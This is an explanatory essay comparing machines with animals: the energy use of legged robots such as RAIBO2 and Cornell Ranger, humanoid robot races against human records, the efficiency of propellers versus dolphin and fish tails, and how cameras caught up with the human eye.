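An electric motor can turn more than 90% of its electricity into work when it spins fast under a light load. But in a robot's leg, it spends much of its time holding up weight. To produce torque (turning force), the motor needs a current, which heats the wires even when the motor isn't turning, and doubling the torque quadruples the heat.

RAIBO2, a four-legged robot from the South Korean university KAIST, gives an idea of the size of this loss. *RAIBO2*, a preprint by Lee, Youm and colleagues (2025), lists its motor strength, gear ratio and leg length. By these figures, a 40-kg robot standing still with its knees bent at a right angle would lose roughly 50 watts as heat in its four knee motors while doing no work. Muscles also use energy to hold a load. A straighter leg reduces the energy use in both motors and muscles because it shortens the lever on which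 the weight acts. RAIBO2 trotted stably only with its legs up to 86% extended.

Gears reduce the torque a motor must supply, and so the heat it produces, but they add friction. They also make the foot harder to stop, because the motor's inertia felt at the foot grows with the square of the gear ratio. A highly geared leg therefore loses more energy each time it lands. The MIT Cheetah, a 33-kg robot with four legs, used wide motors that produce more torque for the same heat, a single stage of low gearing and light legs. Its circuits also returned energy to the battery whenever a leg absorbed a landing. *Design Principles for Energy-Efficient Legged Locomotion* (Seok, Wang and colleagues, 2015) reports that it trotted at 6 metres per second on 973 watts, a cost of transport of 0.5. Motor heat still accounted for 76% of the energy used.

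The KAIST group measured the losses of RAIBO2 in more detail while it ran at 3 metres per second on 300 watts.

| Where the energy went | Share |
|---|---|
| Heat in the motors | 40.6% |
| Circuits that drive the motors | 27.1% |
| Friction in the joints and gears | 13.4% |
| Computer, sensors and power distribution | 9.6% |
| Feet hitting the ground | 6.4% |
| Feet slipping | 2.9% |

Computers use a larger share of the energy in a small, slow robot. A 2.75-kg robot that learned to walk at MIT in 2004 had a cost of transport of 10.5, which Collins and colleagues attribute to its powerful computer, low weight and slow walking.

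### Economy and ability

Animals need a fair figure to set against these robots. The standard fit to measurements of running mammals and birds uses the exponent of −0.32 given earlier and comes to roughly

cost of transport ≈ 1.1 × (mass in kg)^−0.32

The animal figures are net, meaning they exclude the energy an animal uses at rest. The table's values for the dog, horse and cockroach are estimates from the fit, which insects also roughly follow. The last column gives the estimate for an animal as heavy as each robot. The robot figures are for battery electricity, except for BigDog, which burned petrol.

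| Walker or runner | Mass | Cost of transport | Running animal of that mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockroach | 5 g | about 6 | |
| Dog | 20 kg | about 0.4 | |
| Person, walking | 70 kg | 0.2–0.37 | 0.28 |
| Horse | 500 kg | about 0.15 | |
| ASIMO, humanoid | 52 kg | 2–3.2 | 0.31 |
| BigDog, four legs | about 110 kg | 15 | 0.24 |
| Cornell biped (2003) | 12.7 kg | 0.2 | 0.49 |
| Cornell Ranger (2011) | 9.9 kg | 0.19–0.28 | 0.53 |
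| iSprawl, six legs | 0.3 kg | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| MIT Cheetah | 33 kg | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| DURUS, humanoid (2015) | about 80 kg | 1.6 | 0.27 |
| RAIBO2 (2024) | about 44 kg | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Collins and colleagues give a figure of 0.2 for human walking, while Lee and colleagues use 0.37. Resting metabolism accounts for about 0.1 at walking pace, so the lower figure probably leaves it out.

The Cornell biped and Ranger used no more energy than a person, while ASIMO and BigDog used many times more than animals of their weight. ASIMO and BigDog were built for different purposes from the other two. Honda's ASIMO could climb stairs, turn, step sideways and avoid obstacles, and BigDog carried loads over rough ground. ASIMO's computer constantly controlled every joint to keep it steady, so its motors probably spent much of their energy working against each other. The figure for ASIMO is also fairly rough.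 Collins and colleagues derived 3.2 from its battery size and a claim that it could walk at 1.6 km/h for half an hour, and Seok and colleagues give 2.

The Cornell biped could only walk forwards. Many times it took ten or more steps before reaching a wall or the edge of its table, and on an average day of testing one of its parts broke. Its successor, Ranger, was far more reliable. It had no knees, and its four legs moved in two pairs so that it could not fall sideways. In May 2011 it walked 65 km around a track on one battery charge without stopping or being touched, though a person steered it by radio. According to Bhounsule, Cortell and Ruina's *Design and control of Ranger* (2012), it took 186,076 steps and used 493 watt-hours, a cost of transport of 0.28. A better controller lowered this to 0.19, with 0.11 for the motors and 0.08 for the electronics. But the timeline in Bhounsule, Cortell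 and Ruina's *19 thoughts/ideas from the Cornell Ranger project* (2012) shows that the 0.19 comes from a walk of 5 metres, so 0.28 is the safer figure. The timeline starts with 1.6 in December 2006, so the group cut Ranger's cost of transport almost sixfold in four and a half years.

Legged robots therefore first matched animals' energy economy on flat ground in 2003, or in 2011 if they also had to walk a long way without falling. More capable robots took longer. In *An Overview on Principles for Energy Efficient Robot Locomotion*, Kashiri, Abate and colleagues (2018) still judged that robots' energy economy lagged far behind that of animals. The MIT Cheetah's energy economy was already within a factor of 1.5 of that of an animal its size, but this was on smooth ground.

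The legged robot RAIBO2 was both efficient and fairly capable. In November 2024 it entered a marathon in Sangju, South Korea, on a course with 286 metres of total elevation, slopes of up to 18 degrees and stretches covered in fallen leaves. It finished in 4 hours 19 minutes 52 seconds and used 1,280 of the 2,016 watt-hours in its battery, a cost of transport of 0.25. On downhill stretches its motors worked as generators and recovered about as much energy as the climbs had used. Lee and colleagues compare the 0.25 with a person's 0.37, but an animal of the robot's weight, at about 0.33, is a better match. I would call either comparison a tie. If a power station turns half the energy in its fuel into electricity, the robot's cost of transport doubles to 0.5 when counted from the fuel.

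Most four-legged robots on the market use more energy than RAIBO2 to cover the same distance. RAIBO2 went about three times as far per watt-hour as was typical of recent machines, including the Swiss inspection robot ANYmal and several Chinese and American rivals. But RAIBO2 had no camera to guide its steps, a person controlled it, and its designers expect it to need a different way of moving on stairs and mountain paths.

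### Are the parts to blame?

Motors waste less energy than muscle, and computers send signals faster than nerves, so it is a little surprising that animals stayed ahead of robots for so long. In their *Science Robotics* review *Why animals can outrun robots*, Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024) split runners into five subsystems and compared the best parts used in running robots with the best found in running animals.

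| Subsystem | Where engineered parts lead | Where biological parts lead |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Batteries deliver more power per kilogram; a fuel tank refills ten times faster than an animal digests | Fat stores about 50 times as much useful energy per kilogram as batteries |
| Frame | Carbon fibre is 3–5 times as stiff for its density as bone, and about 10 times as strong | Bone has a finer internal structure, which stops cracks from spreading |
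| Actuation | Motors give at least 10 times the power per kilogram, at up to 90% efficiency against about 30% for muscle fibres | Muscle gives 2–5 times the torque per kilogram of a motor without gears |
| Sensing | Strain gauges can detect much smaller changes | A person has about 250,000 touch and stretch sensors; a robot has a handful |
| Control | Signals in a network cable arrive at least 1,000 times sooner than in a nerve | Brains have far more neurons and connections than artificial networks of similar design |

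Some of animals' advantages are smaller than they look. At the size of a person, gears and springs can close the gap in torque. Fat stores about 50 times as much energy per kilogram as a battery, but a motor wastes less energy than muscle does. If the motor is 90% efficient and the muscle 30%, a kilogram of fat yields about 17 times as much work as a kilogram of battery.

Burden and colleagues also say fat has more than twice as much usable energy per kilogram as petrol, because they take metabolism to be about 70% efficient and an engine 25%. These percentages aren't comparable, because the 70% is the share of energy that reaches ATP, the molecule that powers muscle, and muscle then wastes most of it. The engine's 25% is the share that becomes mechanical work. Fat has no clear lead over petrol in the work it yields per kilogram.

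Burden and colleagues conclude that differences between parts explain little of the gap and that the animal's advantage lies in how its parts fit together. They imagine a runner made from the best of everything, with fat for fuel, carbon-fibre bones, muscles, sensors all over its body and fast cables for nerves. They suspect that even in a simulation where nothing breaks and computing power is almost unlimited, engineers could not make it as agile or as hard to stop as an animal. Nobody has run that simulation, so this is a judgement. They also arrive at integration by ruling out other explanations, so their conclusion is only as good as their list of alternatives. Software is the obvious weak point, because they compare the hardware of control but count the skill of using it as part of integration.

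RAIBO2 gives their view some support, at least on energy. Its designers bought the motors, and none of their individual ideas was entirely new. They chose the gear ratio, leg weight, circuits and way of running together because improving one often makes another worse. Changing the gears, for example, can make foot impacts worse. They trained the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a score. Hard landings and high currents lowered the score. RAIBO2 used half as much energy as the MIT Cheetah per unit of weight and distance, though at half the speed.

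### Races against people

In 2024, Burden and colleagues could still write that animals were faster than robots at every size. Within two years, humanoid robots had become faster than one kind of animal.

Beijing held the first half-marathon for humanoid robots alongside human runners in April 2025. Twenty-one robots started and six finished (Mukherjee, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*, 2026). Operators had to guide them the whole way, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). The winner, Tiangong, finished in 2:40:42, slower than many amateur runners.

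A year later 105 teams took part, and Lightning, a robot from the phone maker Honor, finished in 50:26 without an operator, faster than the human record of 57:20. The Straits Times' *Droids ran a half-marathon this weekend in record time* (2026) reports that about 40% of the robots ran autonomously. The organisers multiplied the others' times by 1.2. One remote-controlled Lightning crossed the line in 48:19 despite crashing into a barricade less than 200 metres from the finish and being helped up, but the penalty raised its time to almost 58 minutes.

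Sprinting followed in August 2026, when Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing (Global Times, *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s*, 2026). It had won the previous year's race in 21.50 seconds (The Indian Express, *Faster than Usain Bolt*, 2026).

| Distance | Best robot, 2026 | Human record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
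| 400 m | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 m | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26.00 s |
| Half-marathon | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s |

The 400-metre time comes from Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026). The 1,500-metre time is the maker's claim, reported in OhMyGeek!'s *Los robots Tiangong bajan de los nueve segundos en los 100 metros* (2026).

In 2026, humanoid robots matched the fastest people at running on flat or paved courses. They are still slower than the fastest animals. Chinese state media reported a top speed of 14.5 metres per second for Lightning, while an ostrich, which also runs on two legs, can reach about 19 and a cheetah more than 25. The robots' builds also suited the task. Lightning stood 169 cm tall with 95-cm legs for the half-marathon, and Honor lengthened the legs by 10 cm for the sprints.

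It is unknown whether the half-marathon robots run as economically as people. The rules allowed battery changes at set stations, but neither the number of changes nor the energy used seems to be public. At ASIMO's cost of transport of 3.2, a 60-kg robot would need 11 kilowatt-hours to cover the distance, or about 45 kg of ordinary lithium-ion cells. At RAIBO2's 0.25, it would need less than one kilowatt-hour, or three to four kilograms of cells. With one or two battery changes, a cost of transport of up to about 1 seems possible, compared with roughly 0.4 for a human runner. The robots are therefore almost certainly more economical than ASIMO, but their energy use per kilogram could be anywhere from slightly less than a human runner's to two or three times as much.

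### Rough ground, range and robustness

A race tests little of what animals use their legs for. Burden and colleagues judged runners on range, agility and robustness, and defined robustness as keeping range and agility when the runner or its surroundings change. Speed is only one part of agility. Animals also turn sharply, recover from shoves, and run through mud, snow and rubble, and some run over obstacles taller than themselves. Ranger could have fallen over a small stone. In Beijing in 2026, robots tripped over kerbs, and one veered off course when a buggy passed.

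Range depends on stored energy as well as economy of movement. Ranger's 65 km is still close to the longest distance for a legged robot on one charge, and RAIBO2 could have gone about 67 km if it had used its whole battery. A person carrying 10 kg of fat has, in principle, enough energy to walk more than 1,000 km. People who run for 100 days manage about 40 km a day, a limit set by how fast they can digest food. A robot can take a fresh battery in minutes, so it may already have the advantage on a route with charging stations, if it doesn't break down.

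Running robots still often break. Xinhua reports in *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026) that the robots collapsed one by one after the 100-metre final, and helpers carried some away on stretchers. In its semi-final, Tiangong had hit the padding beyond the finish line hard enough to start a small fire in its torso, and a robot in the other semi-final fell apart as it ran. Many insects, by contrast, can shed a leg to distract a predator and keep running on the others.

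## Are propellers better than tails and fins?

The tails of dolphins and whales waste less power in the water than most propellers do. Yet a propeller-driven underwater robot needs about a quarter as much energy as a marine mammal of the same weight to cover the same distance. The animal uses more because its muscles waste more energy than the robot's motor, and because it also has to keep itself warm and alive.

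### Moving a lot of water slowly

Propulsive efficiency is the share of the power reaching a propeller or tail that goes into driving the vehicle or animal forward:

propulsive efficiency = thrust × speed / power delivered to the propeller or tail

A swimmer moves forward by pushing water backwards. Its thrust equals the mass of water it pushes each second times the speed it adds to that water. The energy it leaves in the water grows with the square of the added speed, so adding less speed to more water gives the same thrust for less energy. The table shows this for a swimmer that needs 100 newtons of thrust to travel at 2 metres per second.

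| Water pushed each second | Speed added | Useful power | Power left in the water | Highest possible efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 kg | 4 m/s | 200 W | 200 W | 50% |
| 100 kg | 1 m/s | 200 W | 50 W | 80% |
| 1,000 kg | 0.1 m/s | 200 W | 5 W | 98% |

Real propellers do worse because they also spin the water and lose energy to friction on their blades. A larger propeller has more blade surface, which adds friction, and it has to fit under the ship, so engineers use propellers much smaller than the one in the last row.

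A tail can sweep through a lot of water for the animal's size. A bottlenose dolphin 2.4 metres long has flukes, the flat ends of its tail, about 67 cm across, and typically sweeps them up and down through half a metre. A propeller would need to be about 64 cm across to cover the same area, which is probably wider than the dolphin's body. But a fish's tail wastes some power by pushing water sideways, so *The increased efficiency of fish swimming in a school* (2013) defines a fish's efficiency by comparing the power it exerts forwards with the power it wastes sideways.

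### Why a fish's efficiency is hard to define

An engineer can measure a ship propeller's thrust with a sensor on the shaft, but a fish has no shaft, and its body produces both thrust and drag. At a steady speed these forces cancel, so a formula that uses the net force gives every fish an efficiency of zero.

Maertens, Triantafyllou and Yue (2014), in *Efficiency of Fish Propulsion*, recommend a measure that ship designers already use:

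quasi-propulsive efficiency = resistance when towed × speed / power needed to swim at that speed

This measure of efficiency uses the resistance of the same body held straight and towed, so for a given body and speed, the most efficient swimming style uses the least power. Maertens and colleagues compared two styles in a two-dimensional simulation, at about the scale of a 5-cm fish swimming 10 cm a second. Bending the whole body like an eel took about a quarter less power than bending mostly the rear, as a trout does.

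This measure can exceed 100%, because a propeller or a bending body changes the water's flow and can reduce the resistance. Something milder happens behind most ships. The hull drags water along with it, so the propeller works in slower water and needs less power for the same thrust:

quasi-propulsive efficiency = efficiency of the propeller alone × (1 − t) / (1 − w)

Here w is the fraction by which the hull slows the water, and t reflects the extra resistance the propeller causes by drawing water away from the stern. A propeller that is 65% efficient alone becomes 78% efficient behind a hull if w is 0.25 and t is 0.1. Submarines benefit particularly because a single propeller sits directly behind a round hull, and textbook efficiencies for them are around 80%.

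### Gray's paradox

In 1936 the Cambridge zoologist James Gray calculated that dolphins were too weak to swim as fast as they did. His evidence for their speed came from a ship in the Indian Ocean, where an observer with a stopwatch timed a dolphin passing the 136-foot hull from stern to bow in 7 seconds. The ship was travelling at 8½ knots, so the dolphin was swimming at about 20 knots, or 10 metres per second.

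Gray, in *Studies in Animal Locomotion VI. The Propulsive Powers of the Dolphin*, assumed that a swimming dolphin meets the same resistance as a rigid model. For a 6-foot, 200-pound dolphin, that resistance was 42.5 pounds of force, which would take 2.6 horsepower to overcome at the dolphin's swimming speed. Trained oarsmen produced about half a horsepower from perhaps 50 pounds of muscle. With muscle like theirs, the dolphin would need 260 pounds of it, more than its whole weight. It had about 35 pounds, so its muscles would have to produce about seven times as much power per pound as a rower's.

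Gray thought it more likely that the estimate of resistance was too high. If the water slid past in smooth layers (laminar flow) instead of tumbling (turbulent flow), the dolphin would need only 0.3 horsepower, which 30 pounds of ordinary muscle could supply. He made flexible rubber models move like swimming fish and found that they accelerated the water towards the tail, which might suppress turbulence. He admitted that his models were too small to test the idea.

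The biologist Frank Fish explains in *A Porpoise for Power* that Gray compared a dolphin's 7-second sprint with three to five minutes of rowing. Muscle fibres built for short bursts can deliver 2 to 17 times the power of fibres built for endurance. The dolphin may also have got some help from the water moving around the ship. Gray's dolphin needed about 120 watts per kilogram of muscle, well within the ordinary range given earlier for working muscle, while his rowers produced only 16.

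Researchers nevertheless studied laminar flow for decades. In 1960 Max Kramer reported that an artificial dolphin skin cut a torpedo's drag by 59%. This interested navies during the Cold War, but later attempts to verify his results failed. Another researcher towed naked women through water to test whether skin folds reduced drag, and found that they increased it.

Biologists eventually measured dolphins' thrust by training two bottlenose dolphins to swim through a curtain of tiny bubbles and calculating the thrust from the whirls their flukes left behind. Thrust reached 700 newtons in steady swimming and 1,468 newtons in a start from rest, when the muscles delivered about 100 watts per kilogram. Drag was three to five times the theoretical minimum for turbulent flow and about 20 times the minimum for laminar flow. Dolphins therefore have strong muscles and no special way of reducing drag.

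These dolphins swam at less than 4 metres per second, so the experiment did not test Gray's speed. An earlier study recorded a 53-kg spotted dolphin reaching 11 metres per second with a thrust power of about 4.5 kilowatts. If a quarter of its body mass was swimming muscle, each kilogram of that muscle delivered over 300 watts, but the dolphin kept this up for only 1.5 seconds.

### Screws from the 1840s onwards

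Engineers found a good propeller quickly, with some luck. Francis Pettit Smith's 1836 test boat went faster after half of its screw broke off, according to IMarEST's *Battle of the paddles versus propellers*. In 1840 his ship *Archimedes* raced the paddle steamer *Widgeon* between Dover and Calais. The *Archimedes* was slightly slower in calm weather, but she had 10 horsepower less and a burden 75 tons greater, so the testers judged the screw at least equal to the paddle wheel.

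The most famous propeller trial provides little evidence about efficiency. On 3 April 1845 the screw sloop *Rattler* towed the paddle sloop *Alecto* backwards in a flat calm, according to the caption of the National Maritime Museum's *H.M. Steam sloops Rattler and Alecto towing stern to stern*. A tug of war compares how hard two ships pull when barely moving, whereas efficiency depends on thrust at cruising speed.

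Isambard Kingdom Brunel proposed a screw propeller to the owners of the *Great Britain* in October 1840, and three or four blades later worked better on the ship than six. World History Encyclopedia's *SS Great Britain* says a modern propeller is only 5% more efficient than Brunel's. That is hard to check because engineers in the 1840s could not reliably measure a hull's resistance, and the difference depends on which modern propeller is used for comparison. If that figure is right, Brunel's propeller had an efficiency of roughly 0.5 to 0.65.

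The animal figures below and the range for a modern propeller come from the review by Phillips, Haroutunian and colleagues in *Nature in Engineering for Monitoring the Oceans*.

| Swimmer or vehicle | Propulsive efficiency |
|---|---|
| Bluegill sunfish, using its side fins | 0.15–0.2 |
| American eel | 0.43–0.54 |
| *Great Britain*'s propeller, 1840s | perhaps 0.5–0.65 |
| Typical modern propeller, tested alone | 0.5–0.7 |
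| Modern submarine, propeller behind the hull | about 0.8 |
| Bottlenose dolphin | 0.81 |
| Fin whale | 0.85 |
| False killer whale | 0.9 |

The efficiency figures for animals come from models of tails or studies of wakes, so they are less certain than those for propellers. In one laboratory test, a wing-shaped foil moving like a tuna's tail reached an efficiency of 0.87, but a later group that tried to repeat the result got no higher than 0.715. The best swimmers are probably more efficient than an ordinary propeller, though a good submarine comes close to them.

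The first ship propellers were within a factor of two of the best tails in efficiency, but the ships as a whole were 5 to 10 times less efficient than trout-like fish because of their engines. Engines of the 1860s were typically 4–5% efficient, so even with a 60% efficient propeller, only about 3% of the coal's energy drove the ship forward. Trout-like fish turn 15–30% of their food energy into forward motion.

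### From the battery or the food

Phillips and colleagues track the energy losses at each stage of both systems. A false killer whale loses half its food energy in making ATP and at least half of the rest in its muscles. With a propulsive efficiency of 0.9, about 22% of the food energy ends up as forward motion. In a well-matched electric vehicle, about 53% of the electricity ends up as forward motion after losses in the propeller, shaft, gearbox and motor. If a power station turns half of its fuel's energy into that electricity, the vehicle uses about 27% of the fuel's energy for forward motion, roughly the same share as the whale.

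The cost of transport also includes energy that never reaches the tail or propeller. The table comes from the trend lines that Phillips and colleagues give for each group at its most economical speed. The robots are autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs), which travel without a cable or pilot.

| | 100 kg | 1,000 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Marine mammals | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Salmon-like fish, extrapolated | 0.07 | 0.04 |
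| AUVs with propellers | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The AUVs use about a quarter as much energy as mammals and about the same amount as fish. The AUV line is also rather generous, because it relies on battery capacities and ranges that often come from manufacturers, and because the weight includes any seawater that floods the hull. Counting the power station's fuel would double the AUV figures, making them slightly higher than those for fish but still half those for mammals.

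Marine mammals use more energy than fish mostly because they keep themselves warm. In one study, leaving out the energy spent on warmth brought them close to the salmon line. An AUV uses power for its computers and sensors, which engineers call the hotel load. A mammal of similar weight uses about ten times as much power on everything except swimming.

Buoyancy gliders reduce the hotel load to about a watt. A glider pumps oil or water to make itself slightly lighter or heavier than the surrounding water, and its wings turn its slow rise or fall into forward motion. Seagliders, which weigh about 60 kg, have covered more than 4,900 km on one set of batteries. If those batteries held about 10 megajoules, as early ones did, the cost of transport would be about 0.004, roughly a twentieth of the fish line's value at that weight. But gliders travel at only 0.3 to 0.4 metres per second, against about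 2 for an ordinary survey AUV, and can carry few instruments.

The best animal for this comparison is probably the silver eel, which migrates about 5,500 km to its spawning ground without eating. Nine eels of about 0.9 kg swam that distance in a laboratory tunnel at 0.37 metres per second and used 3.45 megajoules per kilogram. Their cost of transport was 0.064, less than a third of the salmon line's value at the same weight. The eel's tail is less efficient than a trout's, but the eel uses very little energy at rest. A 1-kg robot with the eel's cost of transport and a fifth of its weight in batteries would run out of power after about 200 km.

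### Machines with tails

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built RoboTuna in the 1990s, partly to test Gray's paradox. The robot was 1.2 metres long and swam along a tank while attached to a carriage. According to *Swimming with robots*, the robot's makers found that it took much less power to swim than to be towed rigid at the same speed. By the ship designers' measure, its efficiency was therefore above 100%. That figure counts only the power that reached the body and leaves out losses in the motors.

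The Draper Laboratory used RoboTuna's movements for a free-swimming vehicle 2.4 metres long, which reached 1.2 metres per second. Tunabot, a 25.5-cm robot from 2019, beat its tail up to 15 times a second and swam about 1 metre per second. Its builders estimated that a 10 watt-hour battery would take it 9.1 km at 0.4 metres per second. Since the robot weighs about 0.3 kg, that implies a cost of transport of 1.3, more than four times the value on the fish line.

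Tunabot Flex, a robotic fish from 2021, had extra joints in its tail. The added flexibility roughly halved its lowest cost of transport, which was 1.9 at its top speed of 4.6 body lengths a second. At every speed tested, it used less than about three times as much energy as a yellowfin tuna, whereas earlier robotic fish were often 10 to 10,000 times worse. Another group found that adjusting a tail's stiffness to match its speed could double its efficiency. Fish may make this adjustment by tensing their muscles.

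None of this shows that a tail outperforms a good propeller. Phillips and colleagues find that in many cases a propeller could drive a finned vehicle at the same speed on less power. Madeleine, a robotic turtle, used about as much energy as animals of its size and more than similar autonomous underwater vehicles. Part of the problem is that an electric motor works best spinning steadily, while a tail has to stop and reverse twice in each beat.

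*Energy efficiency of underwater robots* found in simulation that undulating snake robots used less energy than propeller-driven remotely operated vehicles. But those vehicles are usually boxy frames, so hull shape could explain much of the difference. No published test up to 2026 seems to show a tail drawing less energy from the battery than a well-matched propeller on the same hull. The propeller remains the better choice for steady travel in a straight line.

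### Turning and noise

Tails and fins are better at turning. Draper's robotic tuna turned at up to 75 degrees a second, far faster than a torpedo-shaped vehicle that steers with rudders, because it could bend its body and push sideways with its tail. A rudder works only when water flows past it, so it is nearly useless at low speed. Extra propellers pointing in several directions can fix this, as on remotely operated vehicles, but they add weight and drag. Fish can also give up efficiency for maneuverability, as the bluegill does with side fins that are very inefficient for travel but useful for getting around among plants.

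Tails are plausibly quieter than propellers, but this has been poorly tested. When propeller blades move fast enough, the pressure beside them drops so low that the water boils into bubbles, which make noise as they collapse. Blades also produce a steady hum that a listener can pick out. A tail that beats a few times a second avoids both, although a robot's gears and motors make noise too. In 2014 the US Navy tested GhostSwimmer, a tuna-shaped vehicle about 1.5 metres long, partly because a tail might be quieter. Navies have also made propellers quieter by using large, slow, curved blades or enclosing the propeller in a duct. A fair test would record a tail and one of these quiet propellers on the same hull at the same speed, but no such recording seems to be public.

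## When did cameras match eyes?

Cameras matched or passed the eye on one measure at a time, over more than a century. By the 1840s a photograph could hold more detail than anyone can take in at a glance, and in 1883 a photograph showed stars too faint for a person to see through the same telescope. By the 1940s television camera tubes registered about as large a share of the light as the eye does. A phone's camera chip still uses more power than the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye.

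### How an eye and a camera register light

Eyes and digital cameras both use a lens to focus a scene onto a surface that absorbs photons and turns some of them into an electrical signal. The retina has two kinds of light-sensitive cell, rods for dim light and cones for colour and bright light. Rose and Weimer (1989), in *Physical Limits to the Performance of Imaging Systems*, put the amplification in a rod at about a millionfold, enough to raise the energy of one photon to that of a nerve pulse. In a camera chip, photons free electrons in silicon. Each pixel collects electrons during the exposure, and a circuit then measures their charge.

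Quantum efficiency is the share of arriving photons that a detector registers. *Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye* defines it for the eye as the chance that a photon reaching the cornea, the eye's transparent front layer, produces a response.

Photons arrive at random, so even a perfect detector gives a grainy picture in dim light. Albert Rose, in *A Unified Approach to the Performance of Photographic Film, Television Pickup Tubes*, compared film, television camera tubes and the eye with an ideal device that has no other source of noise. By Rose and Weimer's version of the formula, a person can pick out a disc from its background if enough photons arrive in an area the size of the disc:

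photons needed = k² / (C² × E)

Here C is the contrast (1 for a black disc), E is the quantum efficiency, and k, about 5, is how far the disc must stand out from the random variation. A perfect detector needs 25 photons to show a black disc, and a 10% efficient one needs 250. A disc only 10% darker than its background takes a hundred times as many.

Researchers can use the same idea to measure the eye's quantum efficiency. They make television pictures from known numbers of photons, then measure how much light a person needs to see the subject equally well. A person who needs ten times as many photons as the picture contains has a quantum efficiency of 10%, roughly the measured value. Rose and Weimer think the figure is nearly constant from starlight to sunlight, after allowing for the eye's shorter exposure time in bright light.

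They were surprised that it was so low, because they thought the eye was nearly perfect in other ways. For example, the most common photons in sunlight carry less than half the energy of those the eye detects best, but a retina tuned to these lower-energy photons would also respond to its own warmth, and the false flashes would ruin its night vision. Silicon can detect photons with almost as little energy, so a warm camera chip slowly fills with electrons freed by heat instead of light. Astronomers cool their chips to avoid this, while the eye works at body temperature.

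### The faintest flash a person can see

Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne (1942) found that people could just see a flash of blue-green light when 54 to 148 photons reached the cornea. About 4% of the photons reflect off the cornea, half of the rest are lost before reaching the retina, and at least 80% of those that reach the retina pass through it. That leaves at most 5 to 14 photons for the rods to absorb.

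Reichardt points out in *Quantum Sensitivity of Light Receptors in the Compound Eye of the Fly Musca* that these photons were spread over about 500 rods. If they landed at random, the chance that any two hit the same rod was between 2% and about 17%. So a single rod must be able to respond to a single photon, although the person needed several such responses to notice the flash.

Establishing whether a person can notice a single photon is harder. Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, built a light source that produces photons in pairs. A camera detected one photon of each pair, so the researchers knew the other had gone towards the subject's eye. Three young men sat in the dark for more than half an hour, then heard two beeps in each trial and said which one had come with a photon.

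In the 2,420 trials where the camera confirmed a single photon, the subjects were right 51.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Only about 6% of those photons would have triggered a signal in the retina, so even a perfect observer could have scored no more than 53%. The result is 1.6 standard errors above 50% and 1.4 below 53%, so it is compatible with either guessing or perfect detection. The better evidence comes from the trials in which the subjects felt most confident, where they were right 60% of the time. When the camera had registered no photon, their confident answers were no better than chance, so stray cues probably don't explain the 60%.

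The finding is still disputed. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* cites another experiment with a single-photon source in which people detected hardly any of the photons, and puts the human threshold at a few to several tens of absorbed photons.

Some animals have better eyes than ours. A wedge-tailed eagle can make out stripes about twice as fine as a person can at the same distance. Lemurs have an advantage at night because their pupils open as wide as the eye's focal length, while human pupils open to only half the eye's focal length. A lemur's retina therefore gets four times as much light per unit of area. Its image must be blurrier, but Rose and Weimer argue that in starlight the shortage of photons limits vision more than the blur does.

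### From plates to chips

The number of separate points in one picture is a better measure for comparing cameras with eyes than the finest detail each can resolve. A camera's finest detail depends on its lens, and a telescope resolves finer detail than any eye. A person sees fine detail, of 60 or more points per degree, only in the middle few degrees of view, and about a million nerve fibres connect the whole retina to the brain.

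By this measure, photography was ahead of the eye almost from the start. The first daguerreotypes, photographs on silvered copper plates, needed minutes of bright light, but they recorded very fine detail. In an 1848 panorama of the Cincinnati waterfront, a microscope reveals shop signs and a clock face that the naked eye cannot read.

Photography next passed the eye on speed. The eye adds up light over about 0.2 seconds in dim conditions, and it cannot see how a galloping horse places its feet. In 1878 Eadweard Muybridge showed how the feet moved, using a row of cameras whose shutters opened for a small fraction of a second.

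A plate can also collect light for hours. In 1883 the astronomer Andrew Common photographed the Orion Nebula for about an hour and recorded stars that nobody could see through his telescope. An hour is 18,000 times as long as the 0.2 seconds over which the eye collects light, so even if the plate was only a tenth as efficient as the eye, it could have registered up to 1,800 times as many photons.

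| Device | Quantum efficiency | Points in a picture | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human eye | about 10% | about 1 million nerve fibres | 0.2 s in dim light |
| Daguerreotype, 1840s | far below 1% | over 100 million on a large plate | seconds to minutes |
| Mature 35-mm film | about 1% | 10–20 million | under 1/1000 s to hours |
| Television tube, 1940s | about the eye's | about 200,000 | 1/30 s |
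| First digital camera, 1975 | perhaps 10–40% | 10,000 | 23 s to record |
| Cooled astronomy chip, 1980s | 70% | 4.1 million | 82 s to read out |
| Phone camera chip, 2025 | perhaps 30%, with colour filters | 50 million | 1/30 s |

Film never matched the eye's quantum efficiency. According to the trade magazine International Projectionist (1947), a television camera tube called the image orthicon was about as sensitive as the eye, and both were more sensitive than film. Rose and Weimer, who had helped develop the tube, later wrote that it read out the picture with a beam of electrons, and that random variation in the beam added noise that limited its performance in dim light.

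The charge-coupled device (CCD), invented at Bell Labs in 1969, moves the electrons from each pixel across a silicon chip to a single amplifier. Kodak's Steven Sasson built a digital camera around one in 1975. Its pictures had 10,000 pixels (100 by 100), about a hundredth of the number of fibres in the optic nerve.

By the late 1980s the best CCDs were registering seven times as large a share of the photons as the eye. Whether that gives a better picture depends on the noise from the chip itself:

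signal-to-noise ratio = E × N / √(E × N + noise²)

where N is the number of photons reaching a pixel and the noise is in electrons. The astronomy chip in the table had an efficiency of 70% and a noise of 9 electrons. If the eye counts as a 10% efficient detector without noise of its own, the chip gives the clearer signal only above about 19 photons per pixel. At 100 photons its signal-to-noise ratio is 5.7, against 3.2 for the eye. At 10 photons the eye leads by 1.0 to 0.75.

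This chip reached such low noise only by working slowly and at −90 °C. Chips fast enough for television did much worse. One experimental high-definition CCD, which had to fit its wiring between the light-sensitive parts, had a quantum efficiency of only 14%. Image intensifiers, another way to film in the dark, are tubes that multiply the electrons before readout, so later noise hardly matters. They registered around 20% of the photons, twice as many as the eye.

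### Sensors that count photons or report changes

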